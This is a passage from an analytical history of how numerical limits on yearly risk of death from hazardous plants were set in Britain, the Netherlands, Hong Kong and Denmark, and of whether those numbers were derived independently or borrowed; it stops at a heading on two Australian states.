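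The ICRP estimated the risk to workers from the doses they received. Radiation dose is measured in sieverts, and people in Britain receive about 2 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. The ICRP's limit for workers was 50 millisieverts a year. Pochin, a former member of the commission, explains in *The Importance of Radiation Risk Assessment* (1979) that where employers kept everyone under the limit and reduced doses as far as they reasonably could, the average was usually about 5. The commission estimated a little over one fatal cancer for every 100 sieverts of combined dose, so an average of 5 millisieverts would kill about 6 workers in 100,000 each year. Including hereditary harm to workers' families raised this to 8, and including ordinary accidents raised it to 9 or 10. The total was therefore no more than about 1 in 10,000 a year, comparable with the risk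 in many conventional jobs.

If an employer exposed every worker to the full 50 millisieverts each year, the harm would equal that of an occupation with a fatal accident rate of 1 in 2,900. Pochin compared this to British coal mining between 1967 and 1976. ICI's table, which uses figures from 1964 or earlier, lists coal mining at 1 in 1,000.

For the public, the ICRP reviewed the risks that people face in their surroundings and gave its opinion that a yearly risk of death between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 "would be likely to be acceptable to any individual member of the public". So Helsby and White found a consensus on 1 in a million partly because writers quoted the stricter end of this range, though the same paragraph also supports 1 in 100,000.

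Pochin warned that comparing risks should not by itself decide whether people accept them. He also noted that many other authors had reviewed environmental risks, including Kletz of ICI and the American engineer Chauncey Starr. Bulloch had used Starr's figures for floods and tornadoes five years earlier. In 1973 Gibson had published an article in a digest of the UK Atomic Energy Authority on how much risk employees and the public should bear. By the end of the decade, then, the chemical and nuclear specialists were reading one another.

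### The Royal Society and the Sizewell B inquiry

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a study group's report on risk assessment in 1983. HSE says the criteria it used to advise councils on building near chemical plants incorporated the thinking of the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, "which in turn quoted" the Royal Society group. The criteria also drew on HSE's 1988 document.

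HSE also took the dangers of some sports from the Royal Society's report, and these have a longer history. HSE gave the risk of death in rock climbing as 1 in 25,000 for each hour and in canoeing as 1 in 100,000, both from British data of the early 1960s. Expressed as deaths per 100 million hours, they are 4,000 and 1,000. These are exactly the rates in Bulloch's table, which he had from Sowby's paper of 1964. Two round numbers could match by chance, but the dates match as well, so the Royal Society and ICI were almost certainly using the same old data. HSE's comparison of a 1 in 100 yearly risk to five hours of solo climbing every weekend comes from the climbing figure. (HSE noted that better equipment had made it obsolete for other climbers.)

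HSE's limits began with a planning dispute. The Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build a new type of reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, and Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held an inquiry that lasted 340 days. According to Sirrs, the long technical arguments about reactor safety did not fully reflect what worried the public. In his report, Layfield recommended that HSE "formulate and publish" guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power stations. He added that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how HSE regulated nuclear safety.

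HSE responded with the 1988 document, which it opened to comment and revised in 1992. It compiled tables of the dangers people already run and inferred from them which levels of risk individuals accept for a benefit such as wages and which they usually ignore. HSE did not ask the public about numbers beforehand, so public opinion entered the limits mainly through these inferences, which HSE then gave people the chance to dispute.

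### HSE's reasoning in 1992

HSE began with the nuclear industry's workers. By 1992 it was using an estimate of 5 fatal cancers for every 100,000 people exposed to one millisievert, about four times the ICRP's 1977 figure. Average doses at nuclear sites were between 1 and 5 millisieverts a year, which HSE converted to a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. A few workers received close to 15 millisieverts, the level that the NRPB said they should not regularly exceed, and on the same estimate their risk was about 1 in 1,300. HSE compared these workers to offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers.

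HSE then looked for the most dangerous work that large numbers of people did. It admitted gaps in the statistics, but concluded that a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced higher risks. HSE therefore thought it reasonable to draw the line at 1 in 1,000, between what a large category of workers could just about tolerate for much of a working life and what only exceptional groups should face.

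ICI had reasoned from the same kind of facts to a figure 20 times lower. It based its figure on what a good company had already achieved, whereas HSE based its own on the risk that the worst-off large groups were putting up with. Neither basis is more factual than the other. HSE's also assumes that workers who stay in a dangerous job accept the danger, which is doubtful where a mine is the only large employer in the district.

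A regulator in the United States or France who asked HSE's question could have reached 1 in 1,000 from national death rates, without reading a British document. Pochin listed a rate for American mining and quarrying that averaged 994 deaths per million workers a year from 1955 to 1975, and a rate of 1,020 for French dockers. But the American rate had fallen to 630 per million, or 1 in 1,600, by 1975, so the answer also depended on the year chosen.

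British regulations still allowed a worker 50 millisieverts of radiation a year. On HSE's new estimate, somebody who received that much every year would run a risk of 1 in 400, well above the 1 in 1,000 limit. The Health and Safety Commission had just issued guidance that would in effect hold doses to 20 millisieverts a year, a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000. HSE attributed the change to the ICRP's revised estimates and the NRPB's advice, and did not say that anybody had calculated the dose from the limit. The exact match may be partly due to rounding on both sides.

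HSE spent much less effort on the public's limit. It argued that if 1 in 1,000 was the most a worker should tolerate, it seemed clear that the maximum for a member of the public "could not be less than ten times lower". Taken literally, this requires a limit of 1 in 10,000 or lower, so 1 in 50,000 would also satisfy it. HSE observed that 1 in 10,000 was "as it happens" the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, so it used the comparison to illustrate the number, not to derive it.

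HSE referred readers back to its pages on radiation doses for the reasons behind the gap between its limits for workers and the public. Those pages explained that workers know about the risks they run and have some choice, while the public cannot choose and includes people who are especially vulnerable. They gave the legal dose limits as 50 millisieverts for workers and 5 for the public, a ratio of ten. HSE did not say that it took its own ratio from these limits, but radiation specialists had used a ratio of ten for years, and they were helping HSE write about nuclear power.

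HSE based its lower limit on how people behave, as well as on how little such a risk adds to the ordinary risks of life. It wrote that a yearly risk of 1 in a million "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour", as long as there is a benefit and somebody takes proper precautions. Helsby and White had found almost the same argument in the radiation literature, to which HSE added British examples such as electrocution at home.

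The behavioural test cannot set the lower limit, though. Earlier in the same document, HSE said that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning that childbirth carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and that 5,000 road deaths a year do not keep people off the roads. Both risks are 100 times higher than the lower limit. If HSE replied that a child or a car journey is a large benefit and that drivers do take care, the test would be measuring how much people want the benefit as well as how small the risk is, and it would give a different number for each activity.

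HSE's figure for societal risk came from a study of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where oil, gas and chemical sites were crowded together. HSE staff and specialists from the Atomic Energy Authority assessed the sites from 1976, and risk analysts abroad later took the study as a model. The study estimated that, with safety improvements made, the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. According to HSE, a committee on the transport of dangerous substances then treated Canvey as just tolerable and set an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents with 500 deaths. From that point it drew an FN line on which the permitted frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, with no extra aversion to large accidents. The committee could defend its starting point because public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had all argued over Canvey,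 whereas none of the limits on individual risk came from a decision debated in this way.

### The Hinkley Point figures

Another inquiry reviewed the 1988 limits before HSE revised them. Michael Barnes, a barrister, examined a proposal for a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point in Somerset and reported in 1990. He largely accepted HSE's document as a clear and accurate account of the risks and standards, but proposed stricter limits of 1 in 5,000 a year for the average worker at a plant and 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public.

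HSE declined to make the workers' figure a standard, because an average depends on whom the operator counts. Suppose a station has 100 maintenance workers who each run a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 400 office staff who run none. The average is 1 in 5,000, and the station passes. If the operator also counts 500 people in a distant office, the average falls to 1 in 10,000, although nobody is safer. HSE kept the figure as a check for managers. Its objection to averages was sound, but it left open whether 1 in 1,000 was too high for the maintenance workers.

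HSE took Barnes to mean that he could accept this particular station if it met 1 in 100,000, not that every plant in Britain should. It therefore kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum risk to the public from any large industrial plant and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, a level it thought "broadly achievable and measurable". It still expected that a handful of people near a station might face a risk a little above the benchmark.

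So the number depended partly on what an operator could achieve. HSE used a similar number for new housing near chemical sites, advising against homes where the yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose of heat, blast or toxic gas was above 1 in 100,000. It explained that developers who have not started building can stop at little cost. An old refinery cannot move, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 has to cover refineries too. The cost of compliance is a good practical reason for a lenient general limit, but it does not show that people near an old refinery have agreed to bear ten times the risk.

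### The people who advised HSE

John Rimington, HSE's director general, chaired the working group that wrote the 1992 document, and HSE's chief nuclear inspector was a member. HSE thanked seven outside advisers and listed their posts.

| Adviser | Post given by HSE |
|---|---|
| Geoff Ballard | Chief executive, Safety and Reliability Directorate |
| Donald Broadbent | Department of Experimental Psychology, Oxford |
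| Roger Clarke | Director, NRPB |
| H. J. Dunster | Former deputy director general of HSE and former director of the NRPB |
| Bev Littlewood | Director, Centre for Software Reliability, City University |
| David Slater | Chief inspector, HM Inspectorate of Pollution |
| Brian Street | Non-executive chairman, Air Products |

Three of the seven advisers came from radiation protection or atomic energy. Clarke and Dunster had both run the NRPB. Ballard's directorate belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority, and Sirrs reports that HSE had jointly managed it since 1976 so that other hazardous industries could use its methods of risk analysis. HSE used the directorate's 1978 study of accidents with many deaths, and so did Helsby and White. Street was the only adviser from a company, the industrial-gas producer Air Products. None of the posts was at a consultancy, so the list doesn't support the idea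 that consultants wrote the British limits.

HSE did not say what each adviser contributed, and their posts do not show who proposed which number. The psychologist and the software specialist may have worked only on the passages about human error and computers. But the NRPB was connected to the limits in other ways besides these two men. Its staff had written one of the papers that Helsby and White cited for 1 in a million, Pochin was a member of its board and a former member of the ICRP, and the Commission took its advice on dose limits from the NRPB.

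HSE acknowledged that it based its standards partly on its own experience and judgment, partly on international discussion and agreement, and partly on advice from independent advisers.

### Derivation, inheritance and rounding

The workers' limit is the most fully reasoned of the British numbers. Rounding hardly affected it, since the dangerous trades in ICI's table ran from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 600 a year, which all round to 1 in 1,000. The choice of comparison group mattered far more. In the rates from 1964, coal mining as a whole had a risk of 1 in 1,000. By 1967–76 the average British miner's risk was 1 in 2,900, and in 1992 HSE cited the men at the coal face. As work became safer, HSE had to look at smaller groups to find a risk of 1 in 1,000. This suggests that by then HSE was partly attached to the number itself and used the statistics partly to justify it.

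The limit for the public is just the workers' limit scaled by a ratio, so the question is where the ratio came from.

| Source | Workers | Public | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson, ICI | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 570,000 to 1 in 11 million | about 30 to 570 |
| Barnes, Hinkley Point | 1 in 5,000, on average | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| Legal radiation dose limits | 50 millisieverts | 5 millisieverts | 10 |
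| HSE, 1992 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

HSE's ratio of 10 between the worker and public limits is the same as the one in radiation law and smaller than the others. Radiation practice was changing, though. Guidance at the time held workers to 20 millisieverts, and the departments that authorised discharges worked to a long-term average of 1 millisievert for the public. That ratio of 20 would have put HSE's public limit at 1 in 20,000. HSE most likely adopted a customary factor, which fits its later remark that the upper limits reflected international agreements. Ten is also the easiest factor to use when every limit is a power of ten.

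HSE mostly inherited its lower limit of 1 in a million from earlier publications. At least four had backed that number before 1988, and HSE defended it with nearly the same argument. HSE did not cite them for the number, so the evidence for this is the shared wording and advisers. Its own examples would have fitted a range of limits, because it also described the risks of the safest jobs (1 in 100,000) and lightning (1 in 10 million) as small. HSE was also willing to depart from powers of ten, and used 1 in 3 million for new buildings with many vulnerable people.

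Anyone who cites HSE, the NRPB and the ICRP as three separate supporters of 1 in a million is therefore counting some of the same specialists more than once. The workers' limit is more plausibly HSE's own judgment, although the Royal Society's study group had reviewed the same subject five years before HSE's first edition.

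## Whether the Dutch number was reached separately

The Netherlands generally does not allow homes where a hazardous plant would cause a yearly risk of death above 1 in a million. Its first national limits on individual risk date from February 1984, four years before HSE published its scheme, so Dutch officials cannot have copied them from it. They may still have taken the number from the scientific literature that British specialists were also reading.

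### From filling stations to a national limit

*Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) describes how the limits came about. Ale worked on Dutch risk policy from its early stages. The limits began with liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). Oil-exporting countries used to burn off the gases that make up LPG without charging for them, but after the 1973 oil crisis the oil companies had to pay for them and looked for ways to sell them, including as car fuel. Applications to open LPG filling stations rose sharply. In 1978 an LPG tanker exploded at Los Alfaques in Spain and killed more than 200 people, most of them Dutch according to Ale.

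That year the chief inspector of environmental protection issued interim rules for filling stations. They allowed no houses within 25 metres of the tank, two houses between 25 and 50 metres, eight up to 100 metres and fifteen up to 150 metres. The rules linked building to danger but did not mention probability.

In 1980 the cabinet asked a working committee for a policy on the whole LPG chain, from the ports to the pumps. The committee soon saw that if officials had to compare every alternative, including doing nothing, and decide on safety alone, they would always have to choose the safest option, which might mean having no LPG at all. They could avoid this only by establishing that some remaining risk was acceptable. A 1981 case in Bergen op Zoom showed that this could work. An American company there could stay in business only if the authorities accepted a remaining risk, and they reached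 an arrangement based on a calculation of the size of that risk.

The committee's chairman, Gruijters, then asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop at some point. The committee took environmental standards as its model because they set general limits for pollution, whatever its source. This explains why the Dutch wanted a limit but not how they chose the number, since any number would have answered Gruijters's question.

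About 800 filling stations exceeded the Dutch limits and would have had to adapt, move or close, whereas HSE's upper limits "rarely bite". The Dutch authorities dealt with only 204 of the stations, for lack of money. In 1988 the Dutch government extended its limits to other hazards in a policy paper, *Premises for Risk Management*, although officials knew little about the size of the risks outside the chemical industry. It postponed binding regulations until it knew more about how they would affect planning and permits.

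ICI and HSE had both started from accident records. The Dutch could not have based their number on what existing filling stations achieved, since so many of them failed to meet it. The number must have come from a principle or from a figure already in circulation.

### One per cent of the lowest death rate

Engineers usually explain the number by a principle. The age group least likely to die is children of about 10 to 14, whose chance of dying within a year from any cause is about 1 in 10,000. A hazardous plant should not add more than 1% to that, so the limit is

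1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million a year.

A plant at the limit would then raise the risk of death by 1% for a child of that age and by less for everyone else.

The result hardly depends on the exact death rate. Taking 1% of any rate between about 0.3 and 3 in 10,000 gives 1 in a million once officials round to a power of ten. The result depends much more on whose death rate they use, because 1% of another group's rate can round to a different limit.

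| Whose death rate | Chance of dying per year | 1% of that |
|---|---|---|
| Age group least likely to die | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| British man of 20 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Average over a lifetime | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

With the average death rate, the Dutch method gives exactly HSE's upper limit for the public. So the whole difference between the two countries' limits could come from using a child instead of an average adult. One reason to use a child is that a limit that is small even for the safest person is small for everybody. But a plant adds the same risk to a child as to her grandmother, and the child's good health doesn't determine how much danger she should bear for other people's benefit. The 1% is no better justified than the tenth or the half that ICI's engineers used.

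If Dutch officials did reason this way, they made their own judgment, since nobody at HSE derived a limit from the death rate of children. However, the explanation is usually reported second-hand, and someone who already had the 1 in a million limit could easily have worked backwards, comparing it with the lowest death rate and finding that it came to 1%. The 1984 memorandum is therefore the document to check. If the calculation appears there, it is probably how officials derived the limit. If it first appears in the 1988 paper, officials may have written it to defend a number they were already using.

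Dutch radiation policy derived the number another way. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiation protection* (1994) reports that the government set a maximum of 1 in 100,000 a year for all radiation sources together and derived from it a maximum of 1 in a million for a single source, a tenth of the total. This fits the 1% account, because the total is 10% of a child's yearly risk and the limit for one source is 1% of it.

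The two Dutch figures also match the ends of the range that the ICRP, in its 1977 recommendations, thought the public would probably accept. Powers of ten could easily match by chance, but British writers had relied on the same passage, which makes a shared source more plausible.

The Dutch did not simply adopt the ICRP's limits, though. The international limit on the public's exposure from all sources was 1 millisievert a year. On the estimate HSE used in 1992, that is a risk of about 1 in 20,000, five times the Dutch total. Sources also disagree about whether the Dutch figure of 1 in a million was a maximum or a target for radiation. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history covering 1970 to 1990, describes it as a maximum for cancer-causing chemicals but as a target for radiation, at which the risk was negligible. The Health Council describes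 it as a maximum for radiation too.

### Earlier Dutch numbers

The Netherlands had its own tradition of reasoning about small probabilities, which came from the sea. After the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the government began to set the height of dikes by calculation, and balanced the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent. For the coast it accepted a flood about once in 10,000 years. C. H. Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, applied this to industry in 1972. He assumed that a flood would kill about one inhabitant in 1,000, so that the yearly risk from the sea was

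1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million,

and he considered a risk of that size negligible.

Buschmann's is the clearest separate derivation on the Dutch side. It uses Dutch facts and a decision that parliament had debated, and no British author had anything like it. But its result is a tenth of the later limit of 1 in a million, which he would have reached only if he had assumed that a flood kills one inhabitant in 100.

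Three years later, Van Trier told a safety congress in Amsterdam that 1 in a million was a generally accepted criterion for risks that people choose. For risks imposed on them he wanted a limit 1,000 times stricter, 1 in a billion, which he took from an estimate of deaths in natural disasters by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. Within a few years, two Dutch experts had proposed limits for the public of 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, and the government then settled on 1 in a million, so people who considered Dutch circumstances evidently did not all arrive at the same limit.

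The province of Groningen reportedly set its own criteria in 1979. It had reason to, because ministers had considered storing liquefied natural gas at Eemshaven, a port in the province. If national officials built on those criteria, Groningen is a better place than The Hague to look for the origin of the Dutch number. According to Ale, the committee's idea of a general limit came from environmental standards.

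One in a million was also familiar from food safety. In 1984 Zielhuis, who advised on limits for cancer-causing substances at work, cited an American food safety committee that treated a lifetime risk of 1 in a million as close to zero. Spread over 70 years, that is about 1 in 70 million a year, far below the Dutch limit for plants. Historians of Dutch safety science found many views of where the Dutch figure came from. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the number largely symbolic, while others traced it to the risk from floods, earthquakes and lightning, an argument Kletz of ICI had made.

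### British consultants in Rotterdam

The explosion at Flixborough in 1974 alarmed the Dutch as well as the British. A Dutch company, DSM, owned part of the plant and insisted that such an accident could not happen in the Netherlands. Its own plant at Beek then had a similar explosion, which killed 14 people.

The Rijnmond Authority, which covered the port and refineries west of Rotterdam, published a safety plan in 1978 and set up a committee on the safety of residents (COVO). HSE's study of Canvey Island inspired the committee to commission a similar one. The consultancy Cremer and Warner, which had published an analysis of the Canvey report in 1980, calculated the risks of six Rijnmond installations and reported in 1981. *Better science does not make decisions easier* (Ale, 2014), published nine years before Ale's book, credits the study to the environment ministry instead. The disaster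 risks were high even compared with those of floods. Industry disliked this, and the results on societal risk stayed secret for about five years.

The calculations had been slow and expensive, so the ministry had a computer program, SAFETI, built to do them. Technica, a London consultancy, started work on it in 1981 and issued the first edition in 1984, the year of the LPG memorandum. Companies that apply for a Dutch permit now have to use it.

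David Slater, whom Ale calls a friend and colleague of more than 40 years, headed Technica in those years. HSE's outside advisers in 1992 included a David Slater, by then chief inspector of pollution, who is almost certainly the same man. So HSE took advice from a former consultant whose old firm had worked for the Dutch government. Since the Dutch limits were already in force, he could as easily have carried Dutch ideas to Britain as British ideas to the Netherlands.

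These contacts show that the Dutch learned from British firms how to calculate a risk, but not that anyone in those firms proposed the limit. The discussions around the Rijnmond study led officials to conclude that calculating a risk is not enough to decide whether to accept it. American researchers had already studied how people judge risks, but Dutch officials expected their own public to differ and commissioned new studies. These confirmed the American findings, including that individuals differ in how they weigh the features of a risk. The Dutch did check a foreign result for themselves on this question, although it was not a number.

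The Dutch were more willing to borrow on other matters. To present societal risk, they used the curve that F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, had published in 1967. Ale explains that "Governments do not like to be inventors". Dutch engineers also read much the same authors as the British, among them Starr, Kletz and the American risk analyst William Rowe, whose 1977 book the Dutch LPG study relied on. British and Dutch engineers met at conferences on preventing losses in the chemical industry, and the first European one took place in the Netherlands in 1974. An official who searched this literature for a risk small enough that nobody would mind it would have found 1 in a million several times.

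### Different limits, similar results

Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, argued that British and Dutch criteria do not necessarily mean the same thing even when the numbers are equal, because their legal and historical contexts differ widely. He nevertheless found, to his surprise, that the two countries had ended up with very similar land use and levels of risk.

A risk of one in a million is the lower limit in Britain and the upper limit in the Netherlands. TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards* explains that the Dutch also apply the limit to a place instead of a person, which suits zoning.

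Research teams' risk calculations have differed by orders of magnitude, so how strict a limit is depends on how the risk is calculated. The Dutch dealt with this by requiring everyone to use the same program and manual. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2014), in *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning*, warn that judging risk by a prescribed method is a risk in itself. A company can meet the limit of 1 in a million in the prescribed calculation even if the true risk is higher.

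Different limits can give similar results. Suppose the house beside the invented gas plant has not been built yet. The location-specific risk there is 60 times the Dutch limit, so the Dutch would not allow the house. In Britain that risk is below HSE's upper limit for the public, but HSE also applies stricter advice to new homes. Either accident would deliver a dangerous dose at the house, so the yearly chance of such a dose is 11 in 100,000, which is above the 1 in 100,000 at which HSE advises against building.

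The two schemes have different rules for existing houses. HSE lets the plant keep operating if its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, while the Dutch limit requires action. But most of the 800 filling stations stayed unchanged until at least 2000, when a fireworks explosion in Enschede renewed attention to the subject. During that time, Dutch practice was closer to British practice than the limits suggest.

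The similar results may mean that the two countries value safety about equally. They may also reflect similar plants, costs and calculation methods in two crowded countries. They cannot confirm either upper limit, because the limits differ by a factor of 100 and the results hardly differ. They are better evidence of the level of protection that both governments can afford for new housing, which seems to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

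### A partly separate judgment

The Dutch limit is best counted as a partly separate judgment. Dutch politicians and officials decided for their own reasons to have a binding maximum, and they set it low enough to cause themselves trouble. The dates rule out HSE's scheme as the source. But the number was already common in the radiation and safety literature that HSE's lower limit drew on, and the one clearly Dutch calculation, Buschmann's, gave a number ten times lower. The Dutch limit and HSE's lower limit therefore probably have a common source. If there were proof that the 1984 committee started from children's death rates, the Dutch judgment would count as much more independent.

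This second judgment gives some support to 1 in a million as a level of risk that matters to governments. But it doesn't support 1 in 10,000 as the most risk a member of the public should bear, because the Dutch considered the same kind of plant and chose a maximum 100 times stricter.

The Dutch had no general risk limit for workers to compare with HSE's. In 1992 a Dutch advisory board discussed cancer-causing substances at work. Its trade union members wanted the figure used for the public, 1 in a million, to apply to workers too, and its employers wanted 1 in 10,000, the death rate in safe industries. The board recommended the unions' figure as a target and the employers' as a ceiling, for each substance separately. When the Ministry of Social Affairs later planned risk criteria for workers in general, it commissioned a report on British experience from Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic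 (2003). Rimington had chaired the group that wrote HSE's 1992 document, so if a later Dutch limit for workers resembled HSE's, it would be poor evidence of a separate judgment.

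## How the numbers reached other governments

By the end of the 1980s, governments could find two well-known risk limits for hazardous plants in print. The Dutch allowed no more than 1 in a million a year for people living nearby. HSE allowed up to 1 in 10,000 and normally stopped asking for precautions at 1 in a million. Hong Kong, Denmark, two Australian states and a Canadian council also published limits, most within a few years of HSE's. Their documents partly show how much of the work each did itself.

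Each government's limit gets one of four grades, according to how the government arrived at the number. "Own derivation" means that the government's facts or values led to the number, and that different facts or values would have led to a different number. "Stated adoption" means that the government named a foreign source and printed the number unchanged. "Adoption after local review or change" means that it started from foreign criteria but altered them, asked the people affected, or checked whether local plants could comply. "Source unknown" means that it did not say where the number came from, and its reasons would fit other numbers just as well. Some governments set separate limits for shops, schools and factories, so the grades apply to the limit for housing unless otherwise stated.

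### The method arrived before the limit

HSE's study of Canvey Island influenced work abroad before any British limit did. It inspired the Rijnmond study near Rotterdam, and in 1992 Hong Kong officials cited both of HSE's Canvey reports, from 1978 and 1981, in a published account of their own policy.

Hong Kong had good reason to read them. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020) calls building near hazardous plants inevitable there, because the city is very densely populated and only about a quarter of its land is built up. Tsing Yi, an island with oil and gas terminals, was clearly comparable to Canvey. In December 1986 the government set up a committee to coordinate its control of hazardous plants and the land around them. In 1989 Technica, the London consultancy that had written the Dutch ministry's risk program, reassessed the risks on Tsing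 Yi for the government.

Hong Kong could not have copied an official limit on individual risk from the Canvey reports, because HSE did not publish one until 1988. Its officials could have learned from the reports how to estimate the combined danger from several neighbouring sites. The reports later supplied the starting point for a British FN line, but Hong Kong's present line is 100 times stricter at 100 deaths.

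Officials at Rijnmond had found that an estimate alone does not settle whether to accept a risk. Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority found the same, and wrote in *Criteria for the assessment of risk from industry* (1992) that it needed a "yardstick" to judge the results of risk assessments. As risk assessment spread, regulators therefore needed numerical limits, and the people who introduced the method probably knew which limits their other clients used.

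### Hong Kong between the British and Dutch limits

Since 1988 Hong Kong has judged hazardous plants against a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for anybody outside the site. This is ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public and ten times more lenient than the Dutch one. The government gave little reasoning for it. In its account of environmental policy for 1990, *The Environment*, it called setting such standards contentious and debated throughout the world, then stated the number without a calculation.

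By the mid-1990s the Hong Kong government was more confident, and wrote in a later edition of *The Environment* that its guidelines kept risks to levels "comparable with the most stringent international standards". For individual risk this was wrong, because the Netherlands, Denmark and two Australian states all used a stricter limit of 1 in a million. Hong Kong's limit is looser still in practice, because its officials allow for the time that people actually spend near the plant. The woman beside the invented gas plant faces one and a half times the risk Hong Kong allows, whereas the risk at her house is 60 times the Dutch limit. The government's claim was closer to the truth for very large accidents, since its guidelines all but rule out a plant that could kill more than 1,000 people.

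The Hong Kong government did not name a source for 1 in 100,000 either. The best clue to what its officials had read is the reference list in their 1992 account. Besides the Canvey reports, they cited several HSE guides, two national Dutch policy papers, a 1979 publication by the province of Groningen on its use of norms, and papers from New South Wales and Western Australia. Officials in Hong Kong therefore knew of a provincial Dutch document, which makes Groningen a more plausible origin for other countries' limits as well as the Dutch one. But the references do not show what the officials took from each document.

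Hong Kong was using its guidelines in 1988, although Hung and Lee say that the government published them in early 1990. It cannot have taken the number from the New South Wales paper of 1990, and it could have taken it from HSE's 1989 guidance on land near hazardous sites only if its officials saw a draft. The officials did not cite the 1988 document in which HSE published its limit of 1 in 10,000.

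Western Australia's limit is the closest match among the older references. From 1987 the authority there treated a risk above 10 in a million (1 in 100,000) as unacceptable for housing, and the Hong Kong officials cited a 1988 paper on the Western Australian approach. The number and the dates are consistent with copying. But two governments choosing among a few powers of ten will often match by chance, and no Hong Kong document named here names Western Australia as the source of the limit.

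Hong Kong's government did more of its own work after it had the limit. In 1987, the year after the committee began, about 83,000 people faced a risk above 1 in 100,000 from hazardous plants. Hung and Lee, who work for the Environmental Protection Department, report that the government fitted chlorine stores with equipment to absorb leaks and moved oil and explosives depots away from homes. The number of people above the limit fell to about 1,500 by 1995, rose to about 8,000 around 1998 as waterworks used more chlorine, and reached zero in 2000. With HSE's limit, the government would have had much less to do. Existing compliance was evidently not the reason Hong Kong chose its limit, and the government kept the limit when compliance proved expensive.

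The government reported at the time in *The Environment* that it had reviewed the guidelines after more than four years of use. It formally adopted a revised set in 1993. The interim guidelines had covered only new plants, expansions and new building nearby. The revised ones also covered existing plants and added an ALARP band for risks to groups, but kept the limit of 1 in 100,000. The British influence is clearer in the rules about which plants count as hazardous. Hung and Lee say the threshold quantities, such as 25 tonnes for a store of liquefied petroleum gas, generally follow a 1982 British regulation, with some changes for local conditions.

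A Hong Kong court later helped to decide what compliance means. In 2002 the environment department approved a fuel depot for the airport. The developer's risk assessment listed the sudden loss of a whole tank of fuel as a possible accident but left it out of the calculation as too unlikely. The owner of a nearby steel mill sued and lost in two courts, but in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the permit. The effect of any limit on calculated risk depends on which accidents the analyst includes, and no foreign regulator could have settled that question for Hong Kong.

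The guidelines are still in force. The Hong Kong Planning Department's *Hong Kong Planning Standards and Guidelines* (2025) require a risk assessment for every filling station that sells liquefied petroleum gas, the same kind of site that led the Dutch to set a limit.

### One in a million in Denmark

Denmark's limit comes from Environment Project 112, a 1989 study by Taylor and colleagues that Duijm summarised in his report for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. Taylor's group recommended a maximum location-specific risk of 1 in a million a year for the most exposed neighbour because that figure corresponded to the risk from natural disasters, plants with good safety measures could meet it, and it would add no more than 1% to the risk of death of children aged about 10 to 15.

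The last reason is the one engineers usually give for the Dutch limit, with the same percentage and nearly the same ages. Taylor and colleagues relied on foreign death statistics for it, and Duijm pointed out that the safest ages in Denmark are 6 to 12. Someone starting from Danish figures would have chosen younger children. Denmark therefore probably borrowed the argument from another country, most likely the Netherlands, although Duijm does not name the country. This also shows that people were using the 1% argument by 1989, but not whether Dutch officials had used it to choose their limit in 1984.

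Kletz and Buschmann had also already made the comparison with natural disasters. The claim that good plants could comply is different because it depends on how safe plants can be made in practice. If the best plants had fallen far short of 1 in a million, Taylor and colleagues would have had to recommend something else. But plants that could meet 1 in a million could also have met 1 in 100,000, so this reason only limits how strict the number could be.

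Taylor and colleagues did more original work on how to apply the limit. Many Danish companies would not calculate risks in full, so they wrote a set of rules based on safety barriers, such as automatic shutdown systems. Each barrier earns points, and each point stands for a cut in accident frequency by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). If a fault could happen as often as once a year and might kill a neighbour, the plant needs barriers worth 14 points. Fourteen points cut the frequency by a factor of 10 million, so the neighbour's risk from that fault is at most

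1 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 in 10 million a year.

The rules for rarer faults also give a risk of 1 in 10 million. Taylor and colleagues noticed that this was ten times stricter than their limit of 1 in a million, which a company could use instead of the rules if it calculated its risks. Duijm added that Taylor and colleagues had not considered plants with several possible accidents. If ten separate faults each carried a risk of 1 in 10 million, the total would be 1 in a million, and the two methods would agree. The Danish engineers used the limit to check their rules, but the mismatch did not lead them to question the limit.

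They also proposed limiting accidents that kill at least one neighbour to 1 in 10,000 a year, and argued that this would seldom conflict with the limit on individual risk. The two limits are consistent if any particular neighbour would die in at most 1 in 100 fatal accidents. This is a reasonable assumption for a plant with houses all around it, but not for the invented plant with one house at the fence.

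Seven years later a Danish task force had to advise on safety distances for an underground gas store at Tønder. It based the inner distance on how far gas would spread from one kind of pipe leak, and did not state how often it expected such a leak. It borrowed the outer distance from the practice for gas pipelines. The task force then used the 1989 limits for large accidents to check a distance it had reached by other means. Calculations in the minutes of a meeting showed that 100 to 200 metres was acceptable under those limits.

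### Two Australian states

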